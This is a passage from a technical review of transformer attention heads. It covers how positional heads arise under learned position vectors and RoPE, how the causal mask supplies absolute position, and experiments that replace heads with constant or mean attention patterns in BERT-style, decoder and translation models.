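*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) proves that GPT-2's arrangement is close to the only one that works. When a model normalises before each attention layer, a head can depend on position alone only if the position vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to everything else the heads read. Otherwise, other information affects the head's attention, because normalisation divides everything by the same number. The practical effect may be small. In models trained to add numbers, changing the vectors' lengths by up to about 10% moved sharply focused attention to a different token about 1% of the time.

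### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

GPT-2 Small has 1,024 position vectors of 768 numbers each. Three dimensions explain 90% of their variance, and in those dimensions the vectors form a helix, as *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* shows. Neighbouring positions therefore have very similar vectors.

That rules out the most obvious design for a previous-token head, in which the query points at the previous position's vector. If the curve turned by one degree per token, the positions on either side of the target would score 0.9998 times as much as the target, and the head would need enormous queries to give the target noticeably more attention.

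The early previous-token heads in GPT-2 Small work differently. Their queries point along the helix in the direction of increasing position, so the scores of nearby tokens rise steadily with position. The causal mask removes everything after the current token, and the heads give a low score to tokens that match the current one, including the current token itself. The token just before it therefore has the highest remaining score.

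If the scores rise by 1 per token and the current token has a penalty of 5, the previous token gets 62% of the attention, the one before it 23%, the next 8% and the current token 1%. Real heads spread their attention roughly this much. For example, head 3 of the fourth layer gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens together. A weakness of the design is that it still depends partly on content. In "very very", the previous token matches the current one, so it gets the penalty too.

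GPT-2 Small's sharpest previous-token head is head 11 of the fifth layer, which gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as everything else combined. It hardly uses the original position vectors. Averaging those vectors in groups of ten, which makes ten neighbours indistinguishable, barely changes the head's attention pattern. But stopping every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers breaks the pattern. The head relies on information written into the residual stream by earlier heads with less sharply focused attention, so explaining how it produces its simple pattern requires explaining several other heads as well.

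### Building the same head with RoPE

RoPE adds no position vectors to the residual stream for a query to match. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) shows that its rotations still let a head attend arbitrarily sharply to the previous token. A head with no position encoding cannot do this, because on a text that repeats one token, all its keys are identical and every position it can attend to gets the same weight.

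The construction is the same as for the number-reading head in the previous section, except that the distance is one for every token. All the keys are the same vector, and every query is that vector rotated back by one step.

The difficulty is getting identical keys out of residual stream vectors that differ from token to token. Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, assumes that one direction in the stream has the same value at every position, either because the model has a bias term or because earlier layers have created one. A key matrix that reads only this direction gives every token the same key, and the query matrix is the same matrix rotated back one step and multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. For a token $\delta$ positions back, the score is

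$$s(\delta) = \alpha \sum_{\ell} \cos\big((\delta - 1)\,\theta_\ell\big),$$

where $\theta_\ell$ is the rotation per token of the $\ell$-th pair of coordinates. Every cosine equals 1 at $\delta = 1$. The table shows the sum for a fast pair, a slower pair and both together, with $\alpha = 1$:

| Tokens back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 1$ | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | −0.65 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
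| $\theta = 0.5$ | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.07 | −0.42 | −0.80 | −0.99 | −0.94 |
| Both | 1.42 | 2 | 1.42 | 0.12 | −0.92 | −1.07 | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.18 |

The fast pair nearly completes a full turn after six more tokens, so on its own it gives the token seven back almost the same score as the previous one. With $\alpha = 10$, the previous token gets 56% of the attention and the token seven back gets 38%. Adding the slower pair cancels this false peak, because the slower pair's contribution is lowest there. With both pairs and $\alpha = 5$, which keeps the highest score at 10, the previous token gets 90%, and almost all the rest goes to its two neighbours.

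Wendler built such a head with 32 pairs and tried it on 20 tokens with $\alpha$ set to 1, 10 and 100. The sharpest version looked like the previous-token heads in real models. If trained models use this design, the query and key matrices of their purely positional heads should have rank one, so each matrix reads a single direction of the residual stream. Wendler proposes using this property to search for such heads.

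Fast pairs matter because they separate neighbouring tokens. A one-token step changes the contribution of a pair with $\theta = 1$ by 0.46, so a multiplier of about 11 gives the previous token a lead of 5 over its neighbours. The slowest pair, which rotates by a ten-thousandth of a radian per token, changes by only $5 \times 10^{-9}$ and would need a multiplier of a billion to give the same lead.

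Barbero and colleagues found this preference in Gemma 7B, which has 16 heads per layer and 128 pairs per head. They measured the average length of each pair in the queries and keys, which limits how much that pair can contribute to a score. Most of the length was in the slow pairs. Two heads in the first layer made unusually strong use of the fastest pairs, especially in the keys. One attended to the previous token and the other to the current token. The pattern was regular enough that the researchers could find positional heads by looking for strong use of the fastest pairs, and they report consistent results for Llama 3.1 8B.

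Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the fastest pairs are useful but replaceable. The researchers trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch with the rotation removed from part of each head. When the fastest quarter of the pairs didn't rotate, the fastest remaining pair turned by about 0.1 radians per token. Perplexity was 4.459 on Wiki text, against 4.463 with standard RoPE, but slightly worse on a second dataset, at 6.468 against 6.443. The models presumably built their positional heads from slower pairs or, like GPT-2, across several layers. The paper doesn't report which.

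Su and colleagues justified RoPE partly by arguing that it makes attention decay with distance. Barbero and colleagues show that this holds for special cases, such as queries and keys that point the same way before rotation. A suitable query and key can make attention peak at any distance, and random queries and keys have an average score of zero at every distance. A RoPE head's preference for recent tokens is therefore mostly learned.

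Some heads combine fast and slow pairs. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The fast pairs seem to pick out the previous position, and a band of slow pairs seems to produce the default attention to the start marker. On prose with few apostrophes, the head's attention pattern would look almost constant.

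### Counting back and looking up

Urrutia and colleagues wanted to see positional and symbolic heads form during training, so they designed two tasks that differ mainly in how a token specifies its source. The number task from the previous section requires counting back. In the letter task, each token is a pair of characters. "AG" leads to an earlier pair that starts with G, such as "GD", which leads to one that starts with D, and so on until the chain ends at the answer, a pair such as "C2". Each task had 480,000 sequences of 17 tokens, with equal numbers of one-, two-, three- and four-step chains. They trained a separate model of the same design on each task.

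The number task produced both positional and symbolic heads, and the letter task only symbolic ones. The positional heads carried out an operation the paper calls selective index. At a number $m$, the head attends $m$ tokens back and copies the content there only if it is a letter. The letter at the end of the chain therefore moves one step at a time. An early layer copies it to the number that points directly at it, the next layer copies it to the number that points at that one, and so on. At the last token, the heads in earlier layers also attend to the right position, but they copy nothing until the letter has arrived there. Symbolic heads then carry the answer through the remaining layers.

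The head attends by position, whether or not the token there is a letter. In the paper's hand-built version, the value matrix applies the condition "only if it is a letter" by doubling the coordinates that represent letters and setting all others to zero.

During training, the model learned the number task one chain length at a time, from one step to four, as more positional heads formed. In the letter task, it learned all four lengths at nearly the same time, when the last symbolic head it needed appeared in the final layer.

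Positional heads did much worse on longer sequences. To explain this, Urrutia and colleagues define a head's discrepancy as the largest gap between its highest and second-highest scores on inputs of a given length. For a selective-index head with one rotation frequency $\theta$, the discrepancy at length $n$ satisfies

$$\Delta(n) \le \min\left\{1 - \cos\theta,\; \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}.$$

The first limit is the gap between neighbours, which is small if the rotation is slow. The second arises because the rotation must eventually come back close to where it started. If the circle is divided into $n$ equal arcs, two of the $n + 1$ angles reached after 0 to $n$ steps must fall in the same arc, so some number of steps brings the rotation to within $2\pi/n$ of its starting point. A token that many steps from the target scores almost as highly as the target. The bound on the difference in score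 is 0.068 for 17 tokens and 0.002 for 100.

A symbolic head can use a slow rotation because it has to distinguish letters, not neighbouring positions. With eight letters spaced evenly around the circle and the rotation speed taken from the trained letter model, the corresponding bound falls only from 0.26 at 17 tokens to 0.13 at 100. In both kinds of head, attention also becomes more diluted as the number of tokens grows. A token whose score is 5 higher than every other token's gets 90% of the attention among 17 tokens but only 13% among 1,000.

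To test the prediction, the researchers added irrelevant tokens before the part of the sequence containing the answer. The letter model kept more than 90% accuracy at lengths up to 850, while the number model barely generalised. The theory predicts the direction of this difference but not its size. With the letter model's rotation speed, the bound for symbolic heads reaches zero at around 290 tokens, well before 850. The one-frequency construction leaves out the many other frequencies available to the trained model.

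For the same reason, the result is less worrying for ordinary previous-token heads. In the two-pair example above, the fast pair completes almost exactly seven turns in 44 steps, so on its own it would give the token 45 back nearly the same score as the previous token. The slower pair prevents this confusion because it points the opposite way at that distance. Both pairs line up again after 88 steps, but each additional frequency makes such coincidences rarer. The task is harder for a selective-index head, which must work for many different distances.

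Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-step versions of both tasks to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off. At 32 tokens, every model scored below 50% on the number task and above 88% on the letter task. At 100 tokens, the figures were below 10% and above 65%. These results fit the theory, but nobody examined the models' heads, and the models may fail to count back 40 places in a single pass for reasons unrelated to RoPE.

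### Position without a position encoding

The causal mask gives a model positional information even when the attention scores contain none. A head that attends evenly to every token it can see gives each one a weight of 1/10 at the tenth token and 1/100 at the hundredth. If only the first token writes a particular marker, the head's output contains that marker at a strength of 1/10 or 1/100, and later layers can read the position from it.

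This works only if the tokens differ. If the text repeats one token and the model has no position encoding, attention averages identical values at every position, so all positions stay identical through every layer. The mask is also a poor substitute for an encoding. Barbero and colleagues' Gemma 2B model reached a perplexity of 4.86 on the Wiki data without position encoding, compared with 4.46 with RoPE.

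The mask affects RoPE models too. Suppose a head's scores depend only on distance, through some function $f$. Its attention weights are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp f(i - j)}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{\delta=0}^{i} \exp f(\delta),$$

counting positions from 0. The denominator has one more term at each position, so the weight given to a token three back is larger near the start of a text than further on. If $f$ falls quickly with distance, $Z_i$ soon stops changing. If the head is broad, it keeps growing. Either way the pattern is still independent of the input, but it isn't a single shape that slides along the text.

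Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much absolute position matters in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each head, they predicted the attention scores from distance alone, with a free parameter for every distance, then measured the improvement from adding the two absolute positions. In the most affected heads, the absolute positions explained a further 5% of the variance in Llama, 11% in Qwen and 24% in Mistral. In Llama, the average effect was about the same for random tokens as for natural text, so it doesn't come from content.

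Removing the causal mask cut the effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size. Ruscio and colleagues attribute what remains to the residual stream. The first position can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer is a fixed function of the first token. Heads in later layers that read from it pick up a signal tied to the start of the text. In one Llama model, replacing the embedding of the start marker removed 40% of the remaining effect at the earliest positions.

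The split between the two sources is approximate because it assumes that their effects add up, and because removing the mask from a model trained with one changes everything the model computes. The regression also predicts scores before the softmax, which the softmax denominator cannot change directly, so some of the mask's share probably comes from positional information that attention in earlier layers wrote into the residual stream. The location of the mask's effect is clearer. The effect is largest in the first five positions, falls by a factor of about four over the next seven, and is small after the first 25. For most of a long text, then, a RoPE head that attends by position does so according to the distance between tokens.

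### Why attention is slow to learn a fixed pattern

Fixed attention weights would be easy to store as a table, but a transformer has to produce them indirectly, by learning queries and keys whose dot products give the right weights on every text. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much learning the weights this way slows training in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*.

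In the linear map task, the model sees 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit records whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even. The three positions for each output bit stay fixed throughout training, so the correct routing doesn't depend on the input. A one-layer transformer with eight heads made no progress for long stretches, then improved in sudden jumps. Each jump came when the heads found the sources for one more output bit. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions, the model learned the task almost immediately, so the slow part was learning which positions to attend to.

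When the mixing layer of MLP-Mixer replaced attention, the model learned the parity task about ten times faster. This layer combines positions using learned weights that are the same for every input. Parity may exaggerate how hard fixed patterns are to find in general, since knowing only two of the three correct bits reveals nothing about the answer. But that difficulty also applies to the mixing layer, which still learned faster.

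The order reversed on a second task, where MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer. In this task, the model predicts the successive states of a row of cells. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours, according to a rule that the model must infer from earlier states. The researchers suggest that MLP-Mixer has to learn the three-cell window separately at every position, whereas attention can represent "the same place in the previous state" once and use it everywhere. Longer rows still made the pattern harder for the transformer to learn. With 512 cells per state, it made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with a bonus on the correct positions it started learning within about 100 steps.

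Language models show a similar bottleneck. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using public checkpoints from throughout training. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, each model's probability for the right answer stayed near zero and then rose abruptly. The timing of this jump varied with the random initialisation, and it came earlier on average in larger models. At the same point, some heads changed from nearly even attention to previous-token and copying patterns. The researchers inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, leaving everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement, so the values and MLPs were already largely adequate for the task before the heads learned to attend to the right positions.

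## How many trained heads can be given a constant pattern

When a head's attention pattern hardly changes between texts, an experimenter can replace it with its mean on every input and measure how much worse the model performs. This test shows whether the variation in a head's attention affects the model's output, which a variance or permutation score does not. Results range from almost no drop in performance to a large one, mostly because experimenters measure different things and only some let the rest of the model adapt.

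### Mean patterns in BERT and its successors

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) ran the test on BERT and two later models of the same kind, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in a base version with 144 heads and a large version with 384. For each head, they averaged the attention patterns entry by entry over a task's training texts.

The researchers also standardised the position of the separator token, which these models use to mark the end of a text. Its position normally varies with the length of the text, so a head that always attends to it would not have a constant pattern. The researchers moved it to the last position of every input and, in tasks with two sentences, put a second separator exactly in the middle. This makes the test somewhat easier to pass, because heads that attend to separators now count as constant.

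The method, which the paper calls PAPA, does not change the model's weights. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the vectors from every layer, once with the attention the model computes and once with mean patterns in every head. Across the models and six English tasks, mean patterns lowered scores by 8% on average. The table gives the scores for RoBERTa-base, including a control with all the heads deleted. The last column gives the share of the score lost by deleting the heads that is recovered by using mean patterns instead.

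| Task | Computed patterns | Mean patterns | Heads deleted | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Is the review positive? (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Finding names (NER) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
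| Parts of speech (POS) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

The 8% average understates attention's importance, because a probe can do several of these tasks fairly well from the words alone. With every head deleted, no information moves between positions, yet the probe still labels 80% of reviews correctly. Relative to that baseline, mean patterns preserve nearly everything attention contributes to finding names, but only a quarter of what it contributes to MNLI. This fits the tasks, since adjacent words usually show whether a word is part of a name, while comparing two sentences requires matching words whose positions vary from pair to pair. The MRPC figure is very rough because it is based on differences of a few hundredths.

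Hassid and colleagues also say that no score fell by more than 20%. This makes sense only if they mean 20 points, because the CoLA score fell by 16 points out of 100, a third of its value.

Each head's average pattern carries information specific to that head. When the researchers instead gave every head the same pattern, with attention declining with distance, the NER score was 0.77 and the CoLA score 0.08, no better than with the heads deleted. The choice of texts for the average mattered little, as average patterns from MNLI sentences gave scores within 0.01 of the originals on the other tasks. Training the patterns on labelled examples, starting from the averages, raised no score by more than 0.03.

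To replace only some of the heads, the researchers needed to rank them. They gave each head a mixing weight $\lambda$ and let it use a blend of its computed pattern $A$ and its mean pattern $C$:

$$B = \lambda A + (1 - \lambda)\, C.$$

They trained the weights together with the probe, starting from 0.5, and then replaced the heads with the smallest $\lambda$. Replacing half the heads almost never caused a major drop in performance, and BERT-base and DeBERTa-large sometimes improved. But they ranked the heads separately for each task. A sentiment probe and a grammar probe may be able to do without different halves, so the result doesn't show that half of the heads are constant for every purpose.

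The models did much worse at their original task of filling in missing words. Using mean patterns in all the heads lowered the log probability by an average of 1 to 1.5 in the three base models, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.7 to 4.5. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models tolerate changes badly because they are so specialised in this task. They cite ELECTRA, a similar model trained to detect substituted words instead, which lost only 0.44. However, ELECTRA was much worse at filling in words to begin with. It scored −3.51 with computed patterns, against about −2 for the others, so even with mean patterns the others did about as well as ELECTRA with its attention intact. ELECTRA may have lost less because its predictions were already poor. It's also possible that predicting an exact word requires more input-dependent attention than classifying a sentence does.

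Of the six models, those with higher original scores lost a larger share of their score with mean patterns. RoBERTa's base and large versions averaged 0.81 and 0.83 over the six tasks with computed patterns, but both averaged 0.75 with mean patterns. Better models may make more use of input-dependent attention, as Hassid and colleagues conclude. But the large models also have twice as many layers, and an error that a mean pattern introduces in one layer can grow in later layers.

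### Fixing heads halfway through training

Li and colleagues asked whether a language model could save computation by fixing some of its attention patterns partway through training. They trained a decoder, a model that predicts each next token, with 124 million parameters and 144 heads on 2.5 billion tokens of educational web text. Halfway through training, they selected the quarter or half of the heads with the lowest variance scores, fixed each one's pattern to its mean over 32 texts, and removed its queries and keys. Everything else kept training, including the value and output matrices of the fixed heads. They call this method Selective Attention Freezing. It differs from freezing attention on one prompt because each pattern is an average and applies to all later texts.

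A full pattern for 4,096 tokens has 8.4 million weights, so they stored a compressed version:

$$\hat a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha(j) + \rho(i-j)\big)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp\big(\alpha(l) + \rho(i-l)\big)}.$$

$\alpha$ has one number for each absolute position and $\rho$ has one for each distance, for a total of 8,192 numbers. In the run where the researchers tried this on all 144 heads, the formula matched the mean patterns of 118 heads closely enough. Using the compressed version for the heads they replaced changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

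The table shows how much higher the final perplexity was than in a model with ordinary attention throughout.

| Model | Text length | 25% of heads fixed | 50% of heads fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 4,096 | 0.77% | 2.49% |
| 124 million parameters | 8,192 | 0.58% | 2.06% |
| 124 million parameters | 16,384 | 0.45% | 1.79% |
| 1 billion parameters | 8,192 | 0.51% | 2.03% |

The figures for the smaller model are averages over three training runs, while those for the billion-parameter model come from one run. The 0.77% increase in perplexity is small, from 23.86 to 24.05. After fine-tuning on sentiment, yes/no questions and long reading comprehension, the small models with fixed heads scored within 0.8 percentage points of the originals, although all of them were close to chance on reading comprehension.

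Performance drops faster as more heads are fixed. In one run, fixing 10% of the heads lowered performance by 0.18%, fixing 25% lowered it by 0.66% and fixing 50% lowered it by 2.65%, so fixing the second quarter of the heads lowered performance three times as much as fixing the first.

The timing of the change matters far more than the size of the model. Fixing a quarter of the heads anywhere between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised final perplexity by about 0.7%. Fixing them 75% of the way through raised it by 0.94%, and fixing them after training had ended raised it by 8.2%. The low figures depend on the model recovering during the rest of training. At the midpoint, the replacement immediately raised perplexity by 5.1%, and the second half of training brought this down to 0.67%. The 0.77% in the table therefore measures how well a model can learn to work around fixed heads,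 while 8.2% is the better guide to how much a finished model relies on the variation in those heads.

Tests on single heads underestimate the damage from fixing many heads at once. When Li and colleagues fixed the lowest-variance heads one at a time at the midpoint, the average damage was 0.058%. If the damage added up, fixing 36 heads would do about 2%, less than half of the 5.1% measured when all were fixed together. Single-head damage was also a poor way to rank the candidates. A selection score based on how far each replacement turned the residual stream predicted this damage better than variance did, and the set it picked did less immediate damage (4.1%). After further training, however, that set did worse than the set picked by variance, at 0.79% against 0.67%.

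### Which heads qualify

In the 124-million-parameter models, 21 to 24 of the 36 heads selected for replacement were in the first four layers, compared with 12 if they had been spread evenly. They were mostly broad averagers, as the earlier measurements showed, and on average they gave the first token only 0.023% of their attention.

The same heads qualified for most of training. Of the 36 heads with the lowest variance at the midpoint, 30 or 31 had already been among the lowest 36 a quarter of the way through. Choosing heads at random, with the same number in each layer, would give an overlap of about 13.

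Selecting heads by variance favours diffuse ones, but variance measures more than diffuseness. The rank correlation between a head's variance and the performance lost by fixing its attention pattern was 0.72, and it was still 0.54 after the researchers adjusted for layer and diffuseness.

### Random patterns, random heads and deleted heads

Low cost after further training could mean that the mean patterns capture what the heads were doing, or that the model didn't need those heads much. Li and colleagues ran controls that help separate the two. They repeated the midpoint experiment over three training runs with a different ordering of the data, which is why the first row differs slightly from the earlier table:

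| Change at the midpoint | 25% of heads | 50% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-variance heads get their mean patterns | 0.66% | 2.50% |
| Lowest-variance heads deleted | 0.81% | 3.03% |
| Random heads get their mean patterns | 1.28% | 3.63% |

The random heads were drawn from the same layers, and in the same numbers, as the heads picked by variance. Picking by variance halves the performance loss at 25% of heads, so the score finds heads that are easier to give a constant pattern. But deleting those heads increases the loss by only 0.15 percentage points compared with keeping them with fixed patterns. The loss is small mostly because the model can manage without these heads, given time to adapt.

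A further control kept the selected heads but drew every $\alpha$ and $\rho$ in their patterns at random from a normal distribution. With 25% of heads replaced, the random patterns raised perplexity by about 0.77%, against 0.66% for the mean patterns in the same run. Random patterns of this form are also diffuse, with an effective token count of roughly 550 at the end of a 4,096-token text, so they may resemble the originals in the way that matters. At 50%, the increases were about 3.2% and 2.6%. The exact weights evidently matter, but not very much for the first quarter of the heads. Continuing to train the mean patterns lowered perplexity by only a further 0.01%.

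Variance is a poor guide to which heads to delete. Gate-Taylor pruning, which scores each head by how strongly the loss responds to scaling its output, is a better one. Li and colleagues compared the methods on models that had finished their 5,000 training updates and then received 2,500 more at a lower learning rate. Performance worsened by 1.6% when they fixed the patterns of the quarter of heads with the lowest variance, by 2.0% when they deleted those heads, and by 1.3% when they deleted the quarter chosen by gate-Taylor. In the billion-parameter model, the order reversed, with 0.51% for fixed patterns and 0.67% for gate-Taylor deletion, again from a single run. Since deleting a quarter of the heads does about as little harm as fixing the patterns of a quarter, these results give limited support to the claim that a quarter of the model's attention is fixed.

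### An unexpected result on recall

The best evidence that fixed heads still do something useful comes from an associative recall task. Each sequence contains key-value pairs of symbols and later repeats some of the keys. At each repeated key, the model must output the matching value. This requires matching by content, which a head with a constant pattern cannot do by itself.

Li and colleagues briefly trained the models from the later experiment on 512-token sequences with eight pairs, this time giving each method the same amount of training time. They then tested the models on sequences of the same length with more pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

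| Model | 8 pairs | 16 pairs | 32 pairs | 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 99.6 | 81.3 | 47.5 | 26.2 |
| A quarter of heads fixed | 99.7 | 91.1 | 70.8 | 54.4 |
| Same heads deleted | 99.7 | 85.4 | 52.3 | 29.0 |
| Gate-Taylor heads deleted | 99.6 | 80.8 | 48.0 | 26.6 |

The model with fixed heads did far better than the model with the same heads deleted, so those heads must contribute to recall. It also beat ordinary attention, which is harder to explain. The 54.4% is an average of three pretraining runs with a standard error of 8.7, but the fixed heads outperformed both kinds of deletion in every run with 24 or more pairs.

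The advantage depends heavily on the set-up. In the models whose heads were fixed at the midpoint of the original training, accuracy at 64 pairs was 28.3% with fixed heads and 23.5% without. When the researchers lengthened the sequence to 4,096 tokens and kept eight pairs, both deletion methods did slightly better than fixed heads. When they fixed the heads of a model that had already learned the task, it scored 48.8% at 32 pairs, compared with 47.1% for the unchanged model and 60.8% with the same heads deleted. The ranking changed several times during the next 500 updates. The benefit on this task seems to develop as the model adapts to fixed patterns, and these results do not show that constant attention is good for recall in general.

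### A finished model with no retraining

Nearly all these models could adapt to their fixed patterns through training. Li and colleagues instead fixed heads in Qwen3-4B, a public model with 1,152 heads in 36 layers, without training it further. They computed each head's mean pattern on 512 web texts, fixed the lowest-variance heads to those patterns, and tested the model on five multiple-choice or classification tasks.

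| Task | Original | 10% fixed | 20% fixed | 30% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 52.3 | 52.0 | 51.2 | 48.9 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 74.9 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 73.6 |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 80.4 | 79.6 | 77.6 | 75.7 |
| Review sentiment (SST-2) | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 85.4 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 84.5 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 73.1 |

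The average loss was 0.4 percentage points at 10%, 1.8 at 20% and 4.8 at 30%. It varied a lot by task. The model lost very little on everyday physics questions but 11 points on questions about a passage, which require it to find the relevant part of the text.

The heads were also distributed differently from those in the small models. At 10%, 37 came from the first third of the layers, 31 from the middle third and 47 from the last. The finding that such heads are mostly in early layers therefore applies to small models with brief training, and it may not hold for larger ones.

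Selecting heads by KL divergence instead of variance lowered scores much more, by an average of 3.3 points at 10% and 12.1 at 20%. At 20%, the sentiment score dropped to 63%, on a task where always giving the same answer scores about 50%. This seems odd because the KL-selected heads were closer to constant by that measure, with a median divergence from the mean pattern of 0.30, against 0.58 for the heads selected by variance.

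A head that reads the previous token on 95% of texts and some other token on the remaining 5% has an average KL divergence of 0.20 and a variance (average squared deviation) of 0.095. The earlier diffuse head, which alternates between two separate sets of 100 tokens, has a KL divergence of 0.69 and a variance of 0.005. Choosing heads by lowest KL divergence would therefore fix the sharp head first, while choosing by lowest variance would fix the diffuse one first. Fixing the sharp head does real harm if its rare departures are important, whereas the diffuse head writes an average over many tokens whether or not it is fixed. This could explain the results, but Li and colleagues didn't examine what the selected heads do. Whatever the explanation, the heads whose patterns are closest to constant are not always the ones that can be fixed with the least harm.

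### Counting by where attention lands

Recording attention patterns is easier than replacing them, so researchers can survey larger models. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of all attention went to attention sinks, which are positions, such as the first token, that receive much attention but carry little information. Of the rest, a little over half stayed within 64 tokens of the current one: 7% on the current token, 8% on the previous token, 18% on the six or seven before that, and 19% on earlier tokens in that range. Another 18% went to content words at least 65 tokens away.

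A head that always reads nearby tokens can still choose among them by content, so heads in the local half don't necessarily have fixed attention. The same caveat applies to the BERT counts from 2019. A head with a constant pattern could also be mistaken for one that selects by content. Oskin found that 490 heads gave distant content words more of their non-sink attention than they gave any other category. A head that spread its attention evenly over 2,000 tokens could easily fall into that group, because most of the tokens are distant.

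Few heads had a single role. The previous token was the top category for 214 heads, but the median head in the model gave its top category only 23% of its non-sink attention. The local share of attention varied little with depth, from 48% to 57%. If local attention were a good stand-in for replaceable attention, we would expect more of it in the early layers, where replaceable heads were concentrated in Li and colleagues' small models.

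In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) looked at attention maps from Gemma-3-4B as it answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. A large majority of the heads attended mainly to the start marker or the current token. Some of the others, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention evenly, and some had a scattered, sparse pattern. Individual heads seemed to keep their type of pattern when the input changed. Sok and colleagues present this as a qualitative observation that needs more rigorous testing. The exam format probably makes the maps look more stable than they would on varied prose.

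They also suggest that a head attending only to the current token acts as an identity map and adds nothing. That doesn't follow, because the head's OV circuit still transforms the current vector before adding it back, and the transformation may be useful.

Permutation scores don't give a simple count either, because Urrutia and colleagues give every head two continuous scores, and the number of positional heads depends on the chosen cutoff. The near-uniform heads score high on both and, in these RoPE models, used the fastest rotations. A variance threshold would classify such heads as easy to replace, whether or not one calls them positional.

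### Why no single percentage answers the question

The encoder tests seem to show that all attention can be fixed for an 8% loss, and the Qwen tests that fixing even 30% of the heads does substantial harm. These results are compatible because the tests differed. BERT and its successors attend in both directions, and their probes were trained on the altered vectors, whereas nothing in Qwen was trained to adjust to the change. The probes also had an easier task than a decoder, which must predict every token of a text. Even within one encoder, the size of the loss depends on what is measured. The mean patterns that barely affected part-of-speech labeling increased the same models' perplexity several times over when they filled in words.

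Even for one model, one kind of text and one measure, there is no natural boundary between fixed and variable heads. In Li and colleagues' comparison, perplexity rose steadily as more heads were fixed. A tenth of the heads can be constant if the acceptable increase in perplexity is 0.2%, and half can be constant if the limit is 3%. Without further training of the model, fewer heads could be constant at either limit.

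Average loss also doesn't show how the damage is distributed. A 0.77% rise in perplexity is an average increase in loss of 0.0077 per token. This increase could be negligible at every position, or it could come entirely from one position in 100, where loss would rise by 0.77 and the probability of the correct token would fall by more than half.

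## What models can learn when attention is fixed from the start

The models in the replacement tests all learned with ordinary attention for at least part of their training. Other experiments build constant patterns into a model before training, so its embeddings, values and MLPs develop around those patterns. These experiments show what a model can learn without input-dependent attention, but not whether an ordinary model uses it.

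### Fixed patterns in translation

Most of the early experiments used translation models, which have three kinds of attention. Encoder self-attention works within the source sentence, decoder self-attention works within the translation so far, and cross-attention lets the decoder read from the encoder.

*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) replaced seven of the eight attention heads in each encoder layer with hand-written patterns. Three of these put all their weight on the current, previous or next token, and the other four spread it over longer stretches of the sentence. The eighth head and the whole decoder still learned their attention. On English–German, with 2.9 million training sentences, BLEU was 24.63, against 25.02 with eight learned heads, which was not a statistically significant difference. With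 the one learned head alone, it was 23.87. On Vietnamese–English, with only 133,000 training sentences, the fixed patterns raised BLEU from 26.15 to 29.16, probably because even simple positional patterns are hard to learn from so little data.

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) fixed all the self-attention in the encoder and decoder. Each head's pattern was a bell curve centred on the previous, current or next token, with a weight of 0.40 at the centre and 0.24 on either side. Over eight translation tasks, the change in BLEU ranged from −1.2 to +0.4. On English–Romanian, BLEU fell from 33.0 to 32.9, while removing self-attention altogether lowered it to 27.0. The model needed to mix information between neighbouring words, but learning which ones to mix added little.

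Cross-attention was much harder to fix. You et al. centred each bell curve on the source position that matched the target position, after adjusting for the average difference in sentence length. With this rule added, BLEU was about 5 to 10 points below the ordinary model's. On the smaller English–German dataset it fell to 21.1, compared with 30.0 for the ordinary model, but a single learned cross-attention head in the last decoder layer raised it to 28.2. Fixed cross-attention probably does worse because word order differs between languages. The previous word is always one position back, but the source word to translate next can be almost anywhere, since a German verb at the end of a clause may correspond to an English verb near its start.

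Models with only the self-attention fixed also became worse than the ordinary model at making verbs agree with their subjects as the distance between verb and subject grew. This barely affected their BLEU scores.

### Learning the constant

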